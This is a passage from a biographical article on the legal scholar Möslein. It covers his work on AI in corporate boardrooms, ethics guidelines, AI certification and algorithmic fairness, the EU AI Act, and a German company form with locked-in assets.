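This is a strong objection to Möslein's claim that the rules on conflicts of interest would lose significance, because those rules would still have to cover the people who choose and train the system. Döding is closer to Möslein on the timing of control, concluding that company law's present methods cannot guide an AI's decisions and that legislators could instead start with its development and training.

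### The forecast for 2025

At the end of the 2017 paper, Möslein cited a World Economic Forum survey in which nearly half of the respondents expected an AI to sit on a company's board by 2025. This has not lawfully happened in Germany. In June 2026 the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law confirmed that the management board of an AG must still consist of humans.

The institute also mentions a growing number of press reports about foreign companies that use AI in leadership roles, but it names no AI that is legally a director. The reports about Vital are a good reason for caution, because a company can announce an AI board member without giving it a director's vote or duties. Vital had fulfilled the forecast by 2014 if a seat as an observer is enough, but the institute's account provides no evidence that the forecast came true if the AI must legally be a director.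 The institute thinks other countries may still allow AI directors, and expects that competition between legal systems would then force German legislators to consider a change.

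## Digital law institute, AI regulation and the move to Vienna, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, the year his ZIP article on AI and company boards appeared, Möslein became founding director of IRDi, Marburg's institute for digital law. He held that post until 2026, according to the University of Vienna.

IRDi opened on 6 July 2018 with a one-day conference. The programme, Philipps-Universität Marburg's *Digitalisierung* (2018), was almost entirely about finance. Jürgen Ellenberger, vice-president of the Federal Court of Justice, spoke on online banking, and others covered the German fintech market, crowdfunding, automated investment, online insurance contracts and initial coin offerings, in which a firm raises money by selling new digital tokens. Only the blockchain talk had a title broader than finance, and no talk was about company boards. Finance was a sensible place to start because firms were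 already selling these products and supervisors had to decide which rules applied. One speaker came from BaFin and another from Scalable Capital, a robo-adviser of the kind Möslein had written about in 2017.

Möslein, then vice-dean of the law faculty, opened the conference, and his Marburg colleague Sebastian Omlor closed it. With Martin Will, they edit *Schriften zum Recht der Digitalisierung*, a Mohr Siebeck series for dissertations, postdoctoral theses and other monographs. The series has a much wider scope than the conference. According to its description, it includes artificial intelligence, blockchain and the platform economy, but focuses on how digitalisation affects the central areas of public and private law. Möslein's own work has the same focus. He usually asks what an existing duty requires once software is involved, and seldom proposes a separate law for machines.

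### Ethics guidelines and directors' duties

On 2 December 2020 Möslein gave an online lecture at the University of Glasgow with nearly the same title as his 2017 paper on robots in the boardroom. He was now less interested in whether robots could replace human directors than in whether directors could, or even had to, delegate decisions to AI, and what they owed the company when they did. There was no case law on this but a growing number of ethics guidelines, and he spent most of the lecture on the guidelines.

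Möslein compared in detail the OECD's recommendation on AI and the ethics guidelines of a 52-member expert group set up by the European Commission. The group completed its guidelines in April 2019. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its recommendation a month later, and its 36 members and six other states signed it. He found that the two were converging on human control of the technology, disclosure of how it works, protection of individual rights and a contribution to the public good, although he thought the last of these too vague to have clear legal relevance.

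Neither document is legally binding. Möslein argued that they could still acquire legal force indirectly, because judges may use them to work out what an existing, vaguely worded rule requires. Lawyers call this the hardening of soft law. He expected it to happen with AI because courts had little experience of the technology, the cases were new, and the same questions arose in many areas of law.

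His example was a board that delegates a decision to AI. Suppose the toolmaker's board buys the supplier for 43 million euros, relying on a valuation by an AI system it has not tested. The system has counted one large contract twice, and the supplier is worth only 30 million. The toolmaker sues its managers for the difference. They owed the company the diligence of a prudent businessperson, but no court has yet decided what that requires when a board uses a valuation system. The judge could use the guidelines, which make humans responsible for ensuring that the technology works properly, to define that duty and conclude that a prudent board would have tested the system. The managers would then be liable for breaching their duty of care.

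Möslein made a similar connection between explainable AI and shareholders' rights to information. If a shareholder asked how the toolmaker's board had arrived at the price, the board might no longer be able to answer simply that the system had calculated it. He also expected the guidelines to give content to the duty of loyalty, which obliges directors to put the company's interests before their own, but his slides give no example.

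He and Horn developed the argument in *Emerging Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They started from a disagreement in Germany. Initiative D21, a large network of organisations from business, politics and research, rejected new regulation of algorithms. The government's Data Ethics Commission considered regulation necessary and did not think ethical principles could replace it. Möslein and Horn objected that both sides treated ethics and law as entirely separate. If ethics guidelines have legal effects, it is misleading to present them as purely ethical. A court could later use them against the directors of a company that had welcomed them because they were voluntary.

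The argument is plausible, but the guidelines may not help a judge much. In the toolmaker's case they are hardly necessary, since the ordinary rules on delegation already require a board to choose and supervise a system carefully. They are also vague, requiring explanations only "as far as possible". Above all, they are meant largely to protect the people whom AI affects, whereas a director's duty of care protects the company. Testing software protects both, but a principle about fairness to customers is harder to turn into a duty owed to the company, unless ignoring it would expose the company to fines or lost business.

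### ZEVEDI and the enforcement of AI standards

From 2020 to 2026 Möslein was also a deputy director of ZEVEDI, the digitalisation research network in Hesse, Marburg's state. Its director is Petra Gehring, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt. In March 2023 ZEVEDI had about 60 active researchers in seven cities.

Möslein was spokesperson of the network's project group on regulatory theories of AI, which ran from September 2021 to February 2023. Its twelve principal investigators included lawyers and philosophers. One of them, Katja Langenbucher, published her criticism of the line Möslein drew between preparing a board decision and taking it in 2023. The group looked for effective ways to enforce standards for AI through law, ethics, technology and the market, according to ZEVEDI's *Regulatory theories of Artificial Intelligence*. The question of enforcement followed naturally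 from the Glasgow lecture, because courts can give guidelines legal force only when somebody sues.

An outside body can certify a system before any lawsuit by checking it against stated criteria, and customers or companies can then rely on the certificate. The group used robo-advisers as a case study in finance and worked out what certification should require in health care. It also held a conference on the quality of AI in July 2022, and three German law journals published the proceedings. Certification resembles the ex-ante control that Möslein had envisaged for robo-directors. It might also ease his worry about giving that task to a state agency, since private bodies can issue certificates.

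The project also included a study of how an AI system's certification, fairness criteria and transparency affect whether users judge its decisions to be non-discriminatory. ZEVEDI does not give the number of participants or the results.

The choice of fairness criterion is important because reasonable criteria can conflict. Christian Haas, an information systems researcher, explains the problem in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI* (2023), a discussion paper led by Pfeiffer and Gutschow for which Möslein wrote the legal section. Suppose a bank's program flags loan applicants who are likely to default, and the bank rejects them:

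| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged by the program | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and would default | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged but would repay | 10 | 4 |

In both groups, 80% of the people flagged would default, so the bank can call the program fair. But the program wrongly flags 10 of the 50 reliable applicants in group A, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in group B, or 5%. A reliable applicant from group A is four times as likely to be refused a loan by mistake, and can reasonably call this unfair. As long as the groups default at different rates, no imperfect program can make its flags equally accurate for both and also equalise the rates of both kinds of error. A certificate that calls a program "fair" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the criterion.

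In the legal section, Möslein insists that the law must judge fairness by objective standards, not personal perception. European directives prohibit discrimination on specific grounds, such as race, religion, disability, age and sex, so an applicant may feel badly treated and still have no claim. The ZEVEDI study was therefore about trust, not legality. Companies have reason to care about both, because customers may avoid a lawful system they believe is biased, and a certificate may reassure them about an unlawful one.

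Möslein also writes there that companies may damage their reputation by ignoring the European ethics guidelines, but that no court or authority can enforce them. This sounds more cautious than the Glasgow lecture. The two positions are compatible if a judge may use a guideline to interpret a director's duty but not enforce the guideline itself.

A working group within the project also wrote guidelines for university ethics committees that assess AI research. ZEVEDI published them in German in November 2022 and in English in February 2023. The guidelines cover the technology's possible effects and the research process, including the treatment of subjects, data protection and quality assurance. Ethics committees can also give non-binding standards practical force by asking for changes before a project begins.

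### What the AI Act made binding

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, less than five months after the Glasgow lecture. Much of the Act's content was familiar from the ethics guidelines. Under the Act, high-risk AI systems must have risk management, suitable data, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and security, and they must be transparent to the organisations that use them. Authorities can impose fines for violations.

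Möslein found it striking that the draft left out the guidelines' general principle of fairness. Its narrower aim was to prevent discrimination, for example through rules on training data. The guidelines' environmental goals mostly ended up in provisions on voluntary codes of conduct.

The Act therefore confirms Möslein's expectation that ethical principles would become binding, but only for some principles and through open legislation. It is not evidence that judges will make them binding through directors' duties, the more original part of his argument. Thomas Burri, his co-author on memberless companies, also focuses on the legislative route. The subtitle of Burri's chapter in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* refers to "fuzzy ethics" diffusing into domestic law.

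Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its use is on a list that includes recruitment and credit scoring. Valuing a takeover target is not on the list, so the high-risk rules do not cover the toolmaker's valuation system. If the toolmaker used AI to select job applicants, it would have to follow those rules. Its managers would have to make sure that it did, because their duties include keeping the company within the law.

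In the 2025 revision of "Robots in the Boardroom", Möslein likewise concludes that company law still has to provide the framework for AI in board decisions. According to the abstract, boards must build the Act's requirements into their oversight of the company, but the Act takes a "market-driven approach" and has no specific provisions on board decisions. The phrase probably refers to the Act's treatment of AI largely as a product. Its duties fall mainly on those who supply or use a system, and it barely addresses how far managers may follow an AI recommendation.

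The rest of the abstract stays close to the 2017 argument on delegation and ex-ante control, but Möslein now also calls for updated fiduciary duties, more transparency in AI decisions and data protection.

He is right about the toolmaker's purchase, but some board decisions may fall under both sets of rules. For example, a supervisory board might use AI to rank candidates for the management board. The Act's recruitment rules could well apply to that system, while company law would still determine how carefully the supervisory board had to consider the ranking.

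The Act's timetable gives company law a larger role for now. The first bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules on general-purpose models since August 2025. Most other provisions followed on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that May postponed the high-risk rules, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules for listed uses such as recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies could use to show compliance. They published the first of these standards in October 2026.

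In the meantime, a board that uses AI to select staff must still comply with data protection and discrimination law, and with its own duty of care. The Glasgow argument could become useful again here, because a judge who needs a standard before December 2027 could consult the Act's high-risk rules, which are more precise than the ethics guidelines and were approved by a legislature.

### A company with locked-in assets, and Vienna

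Möslein also kept working on company law that had little to do with AI. In 2019–20 he was a Global Research Fellow at New York University's Grunin Center for Law and Social Entrepreneurship. Its field is related to corporate social responsibility, a research theme of his Marburg chair, and to a legislative project he joined at about the same time.

In 2020 Möslein and five co-authors published a draft law for a German company whose members have votes but no right to its profits. Members can earn a normal salary for their work, but they cannot take dividends, sell or bequeath their membership, or share what remains if the company closes. The first draft adapted the GmbH. Möslein also co-wrote the 2021 revision and a 2024 version that creates a separate legal form, according to the foreword to *Gesetz zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (Sanders, Neitzel and colleagues,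 2024). Sanders and Neitzel led the work on the 2024 text. It favours human members who take an active part in the business and provides for the dissolution of a company that has none, so it is almost the opposite of a memberless company run by software. The German governing parties promised such a form in their coalition agreement, and the federal ministries of justice and finance set out a plan in their *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026). The national chamber of commerce (DIHK) called it the wrong priority in its *Rahmenkonzept des Bundesministeriums der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz* (2026). The German Bar Association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) warned in its *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept* (2026) that it would make companies harder to finance. In November 2026 the new legal form was still only a government plan, according to *Neue Rechtsform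 für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026), a press release about another critic.

In 2025 Möslein was a visiting professor at Bocconi University's law school in Milan. He moved to the University of Vienna in May 2026 as Professor of Innovation and Law. The Vienna chair has the same research themes and comparative approach as the one in Marburg. According to its web page, the digital economy needs "smart rules" to strengthen trust, responsibility and innovation. Much of Möslein's earlier work on boards depends on German statutes that do not apply to Austrian companies, but the AI Act applies directly in both countries.
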